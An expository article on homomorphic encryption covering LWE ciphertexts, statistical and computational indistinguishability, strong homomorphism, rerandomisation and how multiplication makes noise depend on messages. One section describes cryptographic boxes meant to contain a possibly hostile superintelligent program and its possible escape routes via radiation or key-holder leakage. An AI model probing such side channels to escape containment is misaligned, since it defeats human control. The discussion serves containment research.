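# Pseudorandomness and message-dependent noise in homomorphically evaluated ciphertexts

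## What is an evaluated ciphertext, and who might learn something from it?

Homomorphic encryption allows computation on data while the data stay encrypted. A client encrypts an input x and sends the ciphertext to a server. The server, which has no decryption key, evaluates a function f on the ciphertext and returns a new ciphertext, which the client decrypts to obtain f(x). Ronald Rivest, Leonard Adleman and Michael Dertouzos suggested the idea in 1978. For three decades cryptographers had only partial versions, such as schemes that could add or multiply encrypted numbers but not do both freely. In 2009 Craig Gentry described the first plausible fully homomorphic scheme, which can evaluate any efficiently computable function.

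Cloud computing is the obvious use for homomorphic encryption. Data usually have to be decrypted before anyone can compute on them, as Leroy (2025) pointed out in a lecture at the Collège de France, so a cloud provider that may be untrustworthy ends up with the keys. Gentry (2010), in *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data*, compares homomorphic encryption to a locked glovebox. A jeweller's workers put their hands into the gloves and assemble a ring from the gold inside, but only the owner can open the box. The comparison is imperfect, as Gentry admits, because the workers can see the gold. A server that works on ciphertexts should not be able to tell even which of two known messages a ciphertext contains.

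### Keys and algorithms

An ordinary public-key encryption scheme consists of three algorithms, for generating keys, encrypting and decrypting. A homomorphic scheme has a fourth. In the notation of Halevi (2017), in *Homomorphic Encryption*, a tutorial on the subject, they work like this:

1. Key generation takes a security parameter, a number that sets how hard the scheme should be to break, and outputs a secret key and a public key.
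2. Encryption takes the public key and a message and outputs a ciphertext. It draws new randomness every time, so one message has a great many possible ciphertexts.
3. Evaluation takes the public key, a description of a function and some ciphertexts, and outputs a ciphertext that contains the function's value on the hidden messages.
4. Decryption takes the secret key and a ciphertext and outputs the message.

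Halevi counts everything public as part of the public key. Many other descriptions separate out an evaluation key, the public material that only the evaluation algorithm needs. It usually includes an encryption of the secret key, or of functions of it. One use for this is bootstrapping, Gentry's technique of running the decryption algorithm under encryption to turn a noisy ciphertext into a less noisy one for the same message. The safety of publishing the secret key in encrypted form rests on an extra assumption called circular security.

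The encryption algorithm produces fresh ciphertexts, and the evaluation algorithm produces evaluated ciphertexts. A correct scheme decrypts both properly, but a scheme can be correct even if the server only attaches a description of the function f to the client's ciphertexts and sends them back, leaving the client to decrypt the inputs and compute f. To rule this out, cryptographers also require compactness, which means that the size of an evaluated ciphertext must not grow with the complexity of f.

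A scheme can meet both requirements and still produce evaluated ciphertexts whose distribution differs from that of fresh ones. Halevi calls a scheme "strongly homomorphic" if the two distributions differ only negligibly, and remarks that applications often need less than this. The schemes in common use lack this property without extra steps, because their evaluated ciphertexts differ from fresh ones in their noise.

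### A ciphertext with small numbers

Most current schemes rest on a problem called learning with errors (LWE), which asks for the solution of linear equations that are each slightly wrong. The secret key is a list of numbers s, and all arithmetic is modulo some integer q, so that numbers wrap round to 0 when they reach q. To encrypt a message, one picks a uniformly random list a and a small random error e, the noise, and computes

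b = a·s + encoded message + e (mod q).

The ciphertext is the pair (a, b). Here a·s is the sum of the products of matching entries.

With q = 97 and s = (5, 11), a one-bit message is encoded as 0 if the bit is 0 and as 48 if it is 1. Since 48 is about half of q, the two encodings are as far apart as possible on the circle of numbers modulo 97. To encrypt a 1, we might randomly choose a = (20, 31) and e = 2. Then a·s = 20·5 + 31·11 = 441, which is 53 modulo 97, and b = 53 + 48 + 2 = 103, which is 6 modulo 97. The ciphertext is ((20, 31), 6). Someone who knows s can compute a·s = 53 again and subtract it from 6, which gives −47, or 50 modulo 97. This raw decryption is closer to 48 than to 0, so it rounds to the bit 1.

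Encrypting a 0 with a = (3, 7) and e = 3 gives ((3, 7), 95), since a·s is 92. Anyone can add this to the previous ciphertext entry by entry, without the key, to get the evaluated ciphertext ((23, 38), 4). Its raw decryption is 53, which rounds to 1, the correct sum of the two bits modulo 2. The noises 2 and 3 have also added, to 5. This is the simplest case of noise growing with computation.

Without the noise, an eavesdropper who knew the messages in a few ciphertexts could recover the key. Suppose that e had been 0 in both fresh ciphertexts, and that the eavesdropper knew they contained a 1 and a 0. This would give two exact equations in two unknowns, 20s₁ + 31s₂ = 53 and 3s₁ + 7s₂ = 92, and solving them modulo 97 gives the key, s = (5, 11). With the noise, the right-hand sides are 55 and 95, and the same procedure returns (90, 72), which is far from the key because elimination multiplies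 and combines the small errors until they spread over the whole range. Collecting more equations does not help in any obvious way, because each has its own unknown error.

The noise must also stay small. In the example, rounding works as long as the noise is below about 24 in size, a quarter of q. If a long computation pushed it to 30, the raw decryption of a 1 would be 78, which is closer to 97 (equivalent to 0) than to 48, and the key holder would read the wrong bit. Designers therefore choose q large enough for the planned computation, or bootstrap before the noise reaches the limit.

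Real systems use far larger moduli than the toy example, and their secrets have hundreds or thousands of entries. They also let people encrypt without knowing s. In Oded Regev's public-key version, the public key is a long list of noisy encryptions of zero. A sender adds up a random selection of them and then adds the encoded bit.

Four families of schemes will come up repeatedly:

- CKKS does approximate arithmetic on real or complex numbers and leaves the noise in the decrypted result, much like rounding error.
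- BFV and BGV do exact arithmetic on integers modulo a fixed number and round the noise away at decryption.
- TFHE computes on bits or small integers, also exactly, and relies on fast bootstrapping to keep the noise down along the way.
- GSW uses matrices as ciphertexts, with the secret key as an approximate eigenvector, so that adding or multiplying matrices adds or multiplies the messages.

LWE is thought to be hard because of a theorem in Regev (2024), *On Lattices, Learning with Errors, Random Linear Codes, and Cryptography*, the current version of the 2005 paper that introduced the problem. It proves that an efficient solution to LWE would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for approximating certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), even on the hardest lattices. For efficiency, CKKS, BFV and BGV normally use a ring version, RLWE, which replaces lists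 of numbers with polynomials, and this added structure has turned out to affect how hard the problem is. In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a quantum algorithm that solves some versions of RLWE in quasi-polynomial time, which is far faster than cryptographers had thought possible for very large instances. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, concludes that RLWE can no longer be considered hard for quantum computers, but calls the algorithm impractical.

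According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, Anthropic found no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on the unstructured ones. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, adds that the advantage appears only for rings of extremely large degree, whereas the standardised schemes use degrees of 256 to 1,024. Homomorphic schemes commonly use degrees from a few thousand to tens of thousands, and larger moduli, so estimates made for the standards do not directly apply to them. Statements below about what an efficient observer cannot do assume that LWE or RLWE is hard at the parameters in use.

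### Three observers

Whether an observer can learn anything from a ciphertext depends on who they are and what else they have. We need to consider three kinds of observer separately, and the ciphertext ((20, 31), 6) shows how they differ.

The observer without the key sees the ciphertexts, the public and evaluation keys, and the running machine, including every intermediate result in its memory. This observer is usually the server itself, which also knows the function. To learn anything about the message from 6, the observer would have to know that a·s is 53, which requires s. Semantic security, the standard requirement on encryption, applies to this observer. It requires that no efficient observer can tell encryptions of two chosen messages apart, except with negligible advantage. Halevi gives the example of a client who stores encrypted files on a server and later requests one by sending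 an encrypted index. The server computes an encryption of the requested file and returns it. It holds both the stored ciphertexts and the returned one, but it cannot match them up, because the same file has many ciphertexts and the new one seems unrelated to the old.

Now suppose that the same server also sees decrypted results. The client may publish a statistic that the server computed, or report back that an answer looked wrong. The server still has no key, but it now has information that could only have come from someone who does. With an exact scheme this is the bit 1, and with an approximate scheme it is a number like the 50 in the example, with the noise still in it. The server can get this information without a break-in or any change to the software if a client shares an output.

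For any ciphertext, the key holder can compute the noisy value, here 50, and subtract the encoded message, 48, to find the noise, 2. The key holder is entitled to the messages, but the server may have secrets too. If the function is a company's proprietary model or a query against a private database, the company will want the client to learn nothing about the computation except its output. Halevi treats this as a separate property, circuit privacy, which a scheme can lack and still be secure against outsiders.

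### Where the question comes up

IP Paris' *Towards even more reliable data encryption* gives a typical case of outsourced computing. A patient encrypts medical data and sends them to a hospital's server, which runs a model that predicts the risk of a disease and returns an encrypted prediction. The server is an observer without the key. If the patient then shows the prediction to the hospital, the hospital has seen a decrypted result. The patient is the key holder, from whom the hospital may want to hide the details of its model. (Whether the server ran the right model at all is another matter, since homomorphic encryption by itself gives no such guarantee.)

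Homomorphic encryption can also be used to protect the world from the program being run. In *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, Christiano (2010) asks how one could run an extremely capable program that might be hostile. Christiano doubts that cutting off its screen and network is enough, because every computation also produces heat and electromagnetic radiation, and it is hard to say what such a program could do with them. The proposal is to encrypt the program homomorphically and run it well away from the secret key. The program may leave an encrypted output, which in Christiano's main example should be the code of a second program that passes an automatic safety test. The operators delete the original program, run the test under encryption, and decrypt a single bit that shows whether the second program passed. They run the second program only if it passed, again under encryption,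 and then decrypt its output.

If the program hidden in the box could affect its surroundings in any way that an efficient observer could detect, the observer could distinguish it from an encrypted harmless program, which would break the encryption. This argument covers power use and radio waves as well as the contents of memory, as long as the machine that emits them handles only ciphertexts. It does not cover the machine that holds the key. Christiano notes that computations with a secret key typically leak some data as radiation, which a sufficiently powerful program might recover, and suggests using a quantum computer for those steps or even shredding the key. Christiano also accepts that the safety test may be incredibly difficult to build, and offers the box as a general quarantine that could serve for any problem whose answers a machine can check.

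Thirteen years later, Lysandre Terrisse took up the idea in *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy* (Terrisse, 2023), which treats such boxes as an answer to what Terrisse calls the malign computation problem, roughly how to run a superintelligent program without letting it destroy the world. Terrisse objects to relying so heavily on an unproved assumption like the hardness of LWE, and plans to use a scheme by Min Liang that needs no such assumption. The scheme works only on quantum computers, where Terrisse says it makes a program at most three times slower. Unlike Christiano, who wants a useful answer out of the box, Terrisse would rather decrypt nothing.

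Terrisse does not regard even a perfect proof as sufficient, and cites the 131-B2, a Bell Telephone machine. The American military used it in the Second World War to encrypt with one-time pads, which have provably perfect secrecy. In 1943 a Bell Labs researcher noticed that an oscilloscope across the room spiked whenever the machine combined message and key, and the spikes revealed the message. Terrisse thinks this particular leak would not affect the box, because it arose during encryption and not during computation on ciphertexts, but still puts the chance that a superintelligence could find some flaw at around 95 percent. Slowness is another objection, at least on ordinary computers. *FHE Can't Save Us* (2024), a reply to proposals of this kind, puts the slowdown at between a thousand and a million times.

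Both the cloud customer and the builder of a box depend on what the ciphertexts reveal, and people often settle that question by calling them random. Ciphertexts, fresh or evaluated, need not be uniformly distributed, and noise that depends on the message does not necessarily mean the encryption has failed. The word "random" can mislead people on both points.

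## Are ciphertexts uniformly random, before or after a computation?

Ciphertexts are not uniformly random before or after a computation. As far as anyone knows, fresh LWE ciphertexts look uniform to every efficient observer without the key, but an observer with unlimited computing power could distinguish them from uniform numbers and read the messages. Evaluated ciphertexts may not look uniform even to an efficient observer without the key, and some have patterns that a person could spot by eye.

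### Statistical and computational distance

The statistical distance between two distributions X and Y on the same finite set is

Δ(X, Y) = ½ Σₓ |Pr[X = x] − Pr[Y = x]|.

The statistical distance between X and Y is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when no value can come from both. It also measures how well an observer can tell X from Y. Suppose the observer receives a single value from one of the two and applies a test to it. The observer's advantage is the gap between the probability that a value from X passes and the probability that a value from Y passes. The statistical distance is the largest advantage any test can achieve, however long it takes to run.

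Suppose the toy scheme modulo 97 uses the key s = (5, 11) and an error chosen uniformly from the whole numbers from −3 to 3. For someone who knows the key, an encryption of 0 with a given a can have only 7 of the 97 possible values of b, so the distance of b from uniform is 1 − 7/97, or about 0.93. For someone who sees only this ciphertext and considers every key equally likely, a·s is uniform unless a is (0, 0), and the whole ciphertext is within about 1/10,000 of uniform. The departure from uniformity shows up when the observer also has something else that depends on the same key, such as the public key or more ciphertexts.

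Computational indistinguishability considers only efficient tests. Barak's lecture notes *Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2011) define statistical indistinguishability by a bound on how well any function with output 0 or 1 can tell two distributions apart. They define computational indistinguishability by a similar bound on every circuit of polynomial size, meaning one whose size grows no faster than some fixed power of the security parameter.

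An efficient test may still have a negligible advantage. *On the Security of Homomorphic Encryption on Approximate Numbers* (Li and Micciancio, 2021) calls a function of the security parameter κ negligible if it equals κ^(−ω(1)), meaning it eventually falls below 1/κᶜ for every constant c. For example, 2^(−κ) is negligible, but 1/κ¹⁰ is not. The definition excludes 1/κ¹⁰ because an observer with a polynomial number of samples can amplify an advantage of that size to near certainty, which is impossible with a negligible advantage.

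These definitions describe what happens as the security parameter grows, and they guarantee little at any particular value. For statistical indistinguishability, Barak uses the bound 2^(−n^(1/1000)), where n is the security parameter. This is asymptotically negligible, but at n = 128 it is about one half. For actual parameters, cryptographers instead estimate how many operations the best known attack needs and express the number in bits, so 128 bits of security means roughly 2¹²⁸ operations.

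### Counting the possible ciphertexts

A simple count shows how far LWE ciphertexts are from uniform with realistic parameters. TFHE's *Security estimates and parameter choices* gives the settings of the original TFHE software library: LWE secrets with n = 630 entries, noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹⁵ as a fraction of the modulus, and an estimated security of 128 bits. A comment in the source code of *tfhe 1.6.0*, a newer library, puts the same settings at around 120 bits today. Implementations store the numbers as 32-bit or 64-bit integers, according to *FPT* (2022), a paper on a hardware accelerator for TFHE. With 32 bits, q is 2³² and the noise has a standard deviation of 2¹⁷.

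Suppose an observer has 2,000 encryptions of 0 under one key. The lists a are uniform by design, so we need only check whether the 2,000 values of b could also pass for uniform. Assume that no error exceeds 2²⁰ in size, which is eight standard deviations. If the errors are Gaussian, the probability that at least one of the 2,000 exceeds this bound is about one in 400 billion.

- There are (2³²)⁶³⁰ = 2²⁰¹⁶⁰ possible keys.
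- Each error has about 2²¹ possible values, which makes about 2⁴²⁰⁰⁰ possible lists of errors.
- The key and the errors together fix all the values of b, so at most about 2⁶²¹⁶⁰ lists of b are possible.
- There are (2³²)²⁰⁰⁰ = 2⁶⁴⁰⁰⁰ lists of 2,000 numbers modulo q.

A list of LWE samples therefore almost always lands in a region that makes up at most about 2⁻¹⁸⁴⁰ of the space, where a uniformly random list would essentially never land. The statistical distance between the two distributions is only about one part in 400 billion less than 1.

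This count overestimates the number of TFHE keys because it allows each entry to be any number modulo q. The entries are all 0 or 1, as *FPT* describes, so there are only 2⁶³⁰ keys and the fraction drops to about 2⁻²¹³⁷⁰. The argument requires at least 1,833 samples with unrestricted keys and at least 58 with binary keys.

Given enough samples, the observer can also find the key in principle. The toy scheme has 97² = 9,409 keys. An observer with six encryptions of 0 could try them all and keep those for which every error is between −3 and 3. The right key always passes, and a wrong one passes each check with probability 7/97, so the chance that any wrong key passes all six is about 1 in 750. This search is infeasible with 2⁶³⁰ keys. More generally, Halevi notes that LWE samples determine the secret uniquely with high probability, but that computing it seems to be hard.

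Unlimited computing power exposes the messages just as much. In the toy scheme, subtracting a·s from b gives a number between −3 and 3 for an encryption of 0 and between 45 and 51 for an encryption of 1, so no ciphertext can encrypt both under the same key. The same is nearly true of every public-key scheme that decrypts correctly. *Limits of provable security for homomorphic encryption*, by Bogdanov and Lee, shows this as a step in a larger proof. Given a public key and a ciphertext, an observer with unlimited computing power can pick a secret key at random from those that could belong to the public key, weighting each by its probability given that public key, and decrypt with it. The ciphertext depends only on the public key, the message and fresh randomness, so the chosen key is exactly as likely to decrypt it correctly as the real one. If decryption fails with probability at most ε, this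 test distinguishes encryptions of 0 from encryptions of 1 with an advantage of at least 1 − 2ε.

A correct scheme has a negligible ε, so its encryptions of 0 and 1 are nearly the maximum statistical distance apart. Semantic security requires these distributions to be computationally indistinguishable. A ciphertext under a known public key therefore contains its full message, and secrecy depends entirely on how much computation it takes to extract the message.

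### The decisional LWE assumption

What cryptographers assume about LWE is that its samples look uniform to efficient observers. Choose a uniformly random matrix A with n rows and m columns, a uniformly random secret s with n entries, and a list e of m small errors. Compute b = sA + e modulo q, and separately choose a uniformly random list u of m numbers modulo q. The decisional LWE assumption states that

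(A, sA + e) and (A, u) are computationally indistinguishable.

Halevi notes that, for many choices of parameters, finding s reduces to telling the two distributions apart, so if nobody can find s, nobody can tell them apart either. For a small prime q, the reduction guesses the secret one entry at a time. To test the guess that the first entry of s is k, take each sample (a, b), pick a random number r, add r to the first entry of a and add r·k to b. The result is another valid LWE sample with the same error if the guess is right, and uniformly random if it is wrong. Anyone who could tell LWE samples from uniform ones could therefore check each guess. In the toy scheme, at most 97 guesses for each of the two entries would give the whole key.

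The assumption also covers messages other than 0. A ciphertext is an LWE sample with the encoded message added to b. Adding a fixed number to a uniform number modulo q gives a uniform result, so if the sample is pseudorandom, the ciphertext is too.

The argument for Regev's public-key scheme needs an additional step and uses both computational and statistical distance. Halevi writes the public key as a matrix whose columns are noisy encryptions of zero, and the sender adds up a random selection of these columns. By the decisional LWE assumption, no efficient observer can distinguish this matrix from a uniformly random one. If the matrix is uniformly random and has about 2n log₂ q columns, the number of possible selections is about the square of the number of possible sums, and the sums cover the space almost evenly. The ciphertext is then statistically close to uniform, even for someone who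 has the matrix, and contains almost no information about the bit. An efficient observer who could read bits from real ciphertexts would fail on these, and could use the difference to break the assumption.

Proofs about whole protocols use the same replacement many times. *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (2026) considers clients with separate keys who want to average their private data. Its proof replaces encryptions of zero with uniform ciphertexts one at a time, and each replacement changes an adversary's advantage by at most ε, the largest advantage against RLWE. Replacing a client's real ciphertext with an encryption of zero changes it by up to 2ε, because the proof first replaces the real ciphertext with a uniform one and then replaces that with the encryption of zero. These changes add up, but if ε were 2⁻¹²⁰, a million replacements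 with uniform ciphertexts would still change the advantage by at most about 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

Zama's *Security and cryptography*, the documentation of a current TFHE library, calls the list a in a fresh ciphertext the mask and the number b the body. In theory, the mask is uniform, while the body merely looks uniform once the observer has enough information about the key. In practice, even the mask is usually only pseudorandom. SEAL, Microsoft's open-source homomorphic encryption library, generates its random bytes with Blake2xb or Shake256, which stretch a short random seed into as much output as the program needs, so an observer with unlimited computing power could try all the seeds.

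### Evaluated ciphertexts that anyone can recognise

The decisional LWE assumption applies to samples with independent, uniformly random masks. The evaluation algorithm can produce ciphertexts without such masks. The simplest example is a ciphertext minus itself. Every entry of the result is 0, and it decrypts under any key to 0, the correct value of x − x. With the TFHE settings above, a ciphertext consists of 631 numbers of 32 bits each, so a uniformly random one would be all zeros with probability 2⁻²⁰¹⁹². Anyone can recognise this ciphertext and read its message without a key, but this reveals nothing about x because x − x = 0 for every x.

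SEAL treats such results as errors. By default, it throws an exception when an operation produces a "transparent" ciphertext, meaning one with no component that depends on the key. Microsoft's examples are subtracting a ciphertext from itself and multiplying a ciphertext by a plaintext zero, and its documentation says the results should not count as valid ciphertexts. The check can matter, for example, when a server multiplies a client's encrypted input by its own secret coefficient, which happens to be zero. Without the check, anyone watching the network would see zeros and learn both the answer and the coefficient, but not the client's input.

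Some standard procedures deliberately use ciphertexts that anyone can read. In a scheme Barak describes, an encryption of a bit is the sum of a multiple of a secret prime P, a small even error, and the bit. The number 1 is therefore a valid encryption of 1, with the multiple and the error both zero. Barak uses this in bootstrapping, where the decryption algorithm takes the secret key and the noisy ciphertext as inputs. The server has the key only in encrypted form, but it can input the bits of the noisy ciphertext as they are, because they are already public.

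Doubling a ciphertext can leave a subtler pattern. If q is a power of two, as in TFHE, twice any number modulo q is even, so a doubled ciphertext has only even entries. For 631 uniformly random numbers, this would happen with probability 2⁻⁶³¹. SEAL would not raise an exception for such a pattern, because the result still depends on the key. The pattern would not occur in SEAL anyway, because its moduli are products of odd primes, and multiplying by 2 modulo an odd prime only rearranges the numbers. Whether a computation leaves a visible pattern can therefore depend on details of the arithmetic that are unrelated to security.

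Seen on its own, the sum of two independent fresh ciphertexts has a uniform mask and a body that is as hard to tell from uniform as that of a fresh ciphertext. But anyone who also has the two original ciphertexts can check that they add up to it. In the toy scheme, for example, ((20, 31), 6) and ((3, 7), 95) add up to ((23, 38), 4). Three unrelated ciphertexts would pass this check with a probability of 1 in 97³, or about 1 in 900,000.

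The same test works on every computation that uses no randomness. An observer who knows the function and the input ciphertexts can repeat the evaluation and compare the results. The server that ran the computation can always do this, so it can tell a deterministically evaluated ciphertext from an independent random one. This limits Halevi's statement that there is typically no way to tell whether a ciphertext is the result of a computation or a fresh encryption of the same value. The statement can hold only for someone who lacks the input ciphertexts or does not know the function.

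A pseudorandom ciphertext may not look random once a program has saved it to disk. SEAL can compress its ciphertexts with ordinary compression software, which would be impossible if the files were random bits. Microsoft's documentation explains why this works. A ciphertext is a long list of numbers modulo certain primes. In CKKS the primes may have as few as 30 bits, but SEAL saves each number in 64. With 30-bit primes, almost half of the bytes are zeros, which the compression removes. BFV ciphertexts usually shrink less because their primes are larger. The compression reveals the public storage format, not how evenly the numbers are spread below each prime. For secret keys, however, the documentation warns that the compression rate could in theory reveal something about the key.

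### Strong homomorphism

Halevi's precise definition of strong homomorphism, the property that evaluated ciphertexts are distributed like fresh ones, compares two experiments. Both begin by generating keys and encrypting the input bits. One then evaluates a circuit on the input ciphertexts, and the other makes a fresh encryption of the circuit's correct output. The scheme is strongly homomorphic if the two resulting triples,

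(public key, input ciphertexts, evaluated ciphertext) and (public key, input ciphertexts, fresh ciphertext),

are within negligible statistical distance of each other. The triples include the input ciphertexts, so plain addition fails the definition at once, since anyone can redo the sum.

Bogdanov and Lee use a looser definition, which leaves out the input ciphertexts. The Goldwasser–Micali scheme, a system from the 1980s that can only add bits modulo 2, meets this definition exactly but does not meet Halevi's. It encrypts a 0 as a random square modulo a large number N, and a 1 as a random square times a fixed public non-square. Multiplying two independent fresh ciphertexts gives a ciphertext with exactly the distribution of a fresh encryption of the sum, but anyone with the two inputs can multiply them again and get the same result. If the server also multiplies the result by a fresh encryption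 of 0, the scheme meets both definitions.

In lattice schemes, computation also changes the distribution of the noise. If two fresh errors are each uniform between −3 and 3, their sum lies between −6 and 6 and is most often near 0. The statistical distance between a fresh error and such a sum is 12/49, or about a quarter, and the key holder can see every error. Halevi's remedy is noise flooding, which adds enough fresh random noise to mask the existing noise.

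Some protocols need evaluated ciphertexts to be indistinguishable from fresh ones. In one that Halevi describes, Bob wants to convince Alice that he knows the solution to a puzzle without showing it to her. He encrypts the solution under his own key. Alice evaluates a check on it, which gives an encryption of 1 if the solution is right and 0 if it is wrong. She then tosses a coin to decide whether to send Bob this result or a fresh encryption of 0, and he has to say which one he received. If the puzzle has no solution, both ciphertexts contain 0 and Bob should have to guess. But he has the key, so he can measure the noise. If evaluated ciphertexts are noisier than fresh ones, he can answer correctly every time and convince Alice that he knows a solution when none exists. Halevi's relaxed definition, which requires only computational indistinguishability, must therefore still hold for an observer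 who knows all the randomness used to generate the keys.

Bogdanov and Lee show that an evaluator with the strong property can be used to rerandomise ciphertexts, unless the function it evaluates is constant or amounts to copying a bit, NOT, AND or OR. Rerandomising turns a ciphertext into another encryption of the same bit that is statistically close to independent of the original.

The construction is easiest to follow for the majority function. Given a ciphertext C, the procedure shuffles it among equal numbers of fresh encryptions of 0 and of 1, then homomorphically evaluates the majority of the whole collection. C breaks the tie, so the result encrypts the same bit as C. The evaluator has no way to identify C among the encryptions of that bit, and its output is too short to hold much information about most of them. Bogdanov and Lee bound the output's remaining statistical dependence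 on C by about √(2c/t), where c is the length of a ciphertext in bits and t is the number of fresh encryptions of the same bit. This bound falls slowly as t grows. For ciphertexts of 20,192 bits, reaching 1 percent would take about 400 million fresh encryptions of each bit. With a strong evaluator, however, the output is distributed like a fresh ciphertext, so the procedure can be repeated until the dependence is negligible.

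If the server rerandomises each result before returning it, an evaluator that is strong in Bogdanov and Lee's sense also becomes strong in Halevi's, because the final ciphertext is then nearly independent of everything that came before it except the bit it encrypts.

An evaluator that is only compact gives a weaker result. Its guarantee covers fresh inputs but not the distribution of its output, so there is no reason to expect that repeating the procedure will help. For functions like majority and parity, Bogdanov and Lee still obtain a one-sided rerandomisation, which works for one chosen value of the encrypted bit. Applying it twice to one encryption of that bit gives a pair of outputs statistically close to the pair obtained by applying it once to each of two independent encryptions. The distance can be as small as any chosen inverse polynomial, but it is not negligible. The outputs may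 be distributed very differently from fresh ciphertexts, but they reveal little about which encryption of the bit was the input. This holds even if the evaluator is deterministic, because the randomness comes from the fresh encryptions.

Bogdanov and Lee use this weaker result to show a limit on security proofs. Rerandomised encryptions of 0 are statistically close to one another and far from those of 1, and a powerful prover can convince an efficient verifier of both facts in a short exchange. They conclude that no standard reduction can base the security of such a scheme on a problem outside AM ∩ coAM, a class that researchers do not expect to contain any NP-complete problem. The result covers Gentry's scheme and its early successors. The secrecy of homomorphic encryption is therefore unlikely to follow from P ≠ NP alone, and has to rest on more specific assumptions such as LWE.

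### Looking uniform and hiding the message

Semantic security requires encryptions of any two messages to be computationally indistinguishable from each other. LWE proofs establish this by showing that every message's ciphertext is computationally indistinguishable from uniform. This is a convenient intermediate step, but semantic security doesn't require it. Adding the word "ciphertext" to the front of every ciphertext in a secure scheme would make them easy to tell apart from random data, but the messages would remain just as well hidden. A random appearance also doesn't guarantee that a message is hidden, since a randomly generated password looks uniform even when it is sent without encryption.

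Cryptographers who need ciphertexts to look random therefore make this a separate requirement. Gazi and Stanek (2007), in *On Ciphertext Undetectability*, propose a security notion under which an attacker cannot tell valid ciphertexts from invalid ones, and compare it with the usual notion of indistinguishability. Their notion would suit someone who wants to hide that a file contains encrypted data. *Fast White-Box Adversarial Streaming Without a Random Oracle* (2024), which uses homomorphic encryption in algorithms for processing data streams, lists pseudorandom ciphertexts as a separate property. The property requires only that fresh ciphertexts look like samples from some explicitly described distribution, which need not be uniform.

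A client who sends data to a cloud server, or someone who builds a cryptographic box, needs only the messages to stay hidden. The server must therefore be unable to distinguish a computation on one input from the same computation on another, even if it sees every intermediate result. The patterns above don't help it do this. A ciphertext minus itself is zero whatever message it encrypts, a doubled ciphertext has even entries whether the message was 0 or 1, and the result of an addition equals the sum of the two input ciphertexts for every pair of messages. The server could have predicted each pattern from the function alone, because it needs no secret to evaluate it.

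## How does the noise come to depend on the message?

The noise in an evaluated ciphertext depends on the messages. Encryption draws the noise of a fresh ciphertext independently of the message, so the dependence must arise during the computation. It comes mainly from multiplying ciphertexts, because the noise in the product includes each message times the other ciphertext's noise.

### Multiplying two integers

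The effect is easiest to see in the integer scheme mentioned above. In Halevi's notation, the secret key is a large odd number p, and an encryption of the bit b is

c = pq + 2r + b.

Here q is a random multiplier, not a modulus, and r is random noise much smaller than p. To decrypt, the key holder finds the remainder of c modulo p that lies between −p/2 and p/2. The bit is 1 if this remainder is odd and 0 if it is even.

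When anyone multiplies two ciphertexts, every term that contains p stays a multiple of p. What remains is

(2r₁ + b₁)(2r₂ + b₂) = 2(b₁r₂ + b₂r₁ + 2r₁r₂) + b₁b₂.

This has the form of a ciphertext for the bit b₁b₂, with the noise b₁r₂ + b₂r₁ + 2r₁r₂. If r₁ = 3 and r₂ = 5, the four possible pairs of bits give four different noises:

| b₁ | b₂ | Remainder modulo p | Decrypted bit | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
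| 0 | 0 | 6 × 10 = 60 | 0 | 30 |
| 0 | 1 | 6 × 11 = 66 | 0 | 33 |
| 1 | 0 | 7 × 10 = 70 | 0 | 35 |
| 1 | 1 | 7 × 11 = 77 | 1 | 38 |

The first three products all decrypt to 0, but their noises differ, so the noise contains information about the inputs that the output does not. For example, with p = 1,001 and multipliers 7 and 4, the two encryptions of 1 are 7,014 and 4,015. Their product is 28,161,210, which is 77 modulo 1,001.

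In practice r₁ and r₂ are random and unknown, so a single noise value rarely determines both bits, but it can rule out some combinations. For example, if both bits are 0, the noise is 2r₁r₂, which is even, so an odd noise value means that at least one bit was 1.

The part of the noise that depends on the bits can be a tiny share of the total. If r₁ and r₂ are both about 2²⁰, the term 2r₁r₂ is about 2⁴¹, while the other two terms together are at most about 2²¹. The large term also limits this scheme to evaluating polynomials of low degree before the noise becomes too large for correct decryption.

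### Addition and multiplication in lattice schemes

Adding two lattice ciphertexts adds their noises, as in the toy scheme modulo 97, where noises of 2 and 3 gave 5, but the result differs slightly when both messages are 1. The toy scheme encodes a 1 as 48, so the sum of two 1s contains 96, which is −1 modulo 97. The correct answer modulo 2 is 0, encoded as 0, so the extra −1 becomes part of the noise. With the same errors, two encryptions of 1 would give a sum with noise 4 instead of 5.

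*Leveled homomorphic encryption schemes for homomorphic encryption standard* (Gao and Yates, 2025) accounts for this effect in its bounds. If k BFV or BGV ciphertexts each have noise of at most E, their sum has noise of at most k(E + 1), where the additional k allows for messages that wrap around. CKKS messages do not wrap around in this way, so the bound for CKKS is kE.

Multiplication works differently in each scheme because each one combines the message and the noise in its own way. Write t for the number modulo which BFV and BGV compute. The raw decryption is then

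- m + e in CKKS, where m is the message times a large scaling factor Δ
- m + t·e in BGV
- D·m + e in BFV, where D is about q/t.

In CKKS, multiplying two ciphertexts multiplies their raw decryptions:

(m₁ + e₁)(m₂ + e₂) = m₁m₂ + m₁e₂ + m₂e₁ + e₁e₂.

Everything after m₁m₂ is noise. Suppose Δ is 1,000, the messages are 2 and 3, and the noises are 3 and 5. The raw decryptions are 2,003 and 3,005, and their product is 6,019,015 instead of 6,000,000. The product's scale is Δ², so the server divides by Δ to return the scale to 1,000. This leaves about 6,019, of which 19 is noise, and it decodes to 6.019. If the messages had been 20 and 30, the same initial noises would have left a noise of 190, and if both messages had been 0, they would have left almost none. A contributor to *Relations between bootstrapping, noise and precision*, a discussion on the forum of the open-source library OpenFHE, compares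 dividing by Δ to dropping the last digits in fixed-point arithmetic.

The noise of a BGV product is m₁e₂ + m₂e₁ + t·e₁e₂, plus a carry if m₁m₂ has to be reduced modulo t. For t = 2 and one-bit messages, this is the formula from the integer scheme.

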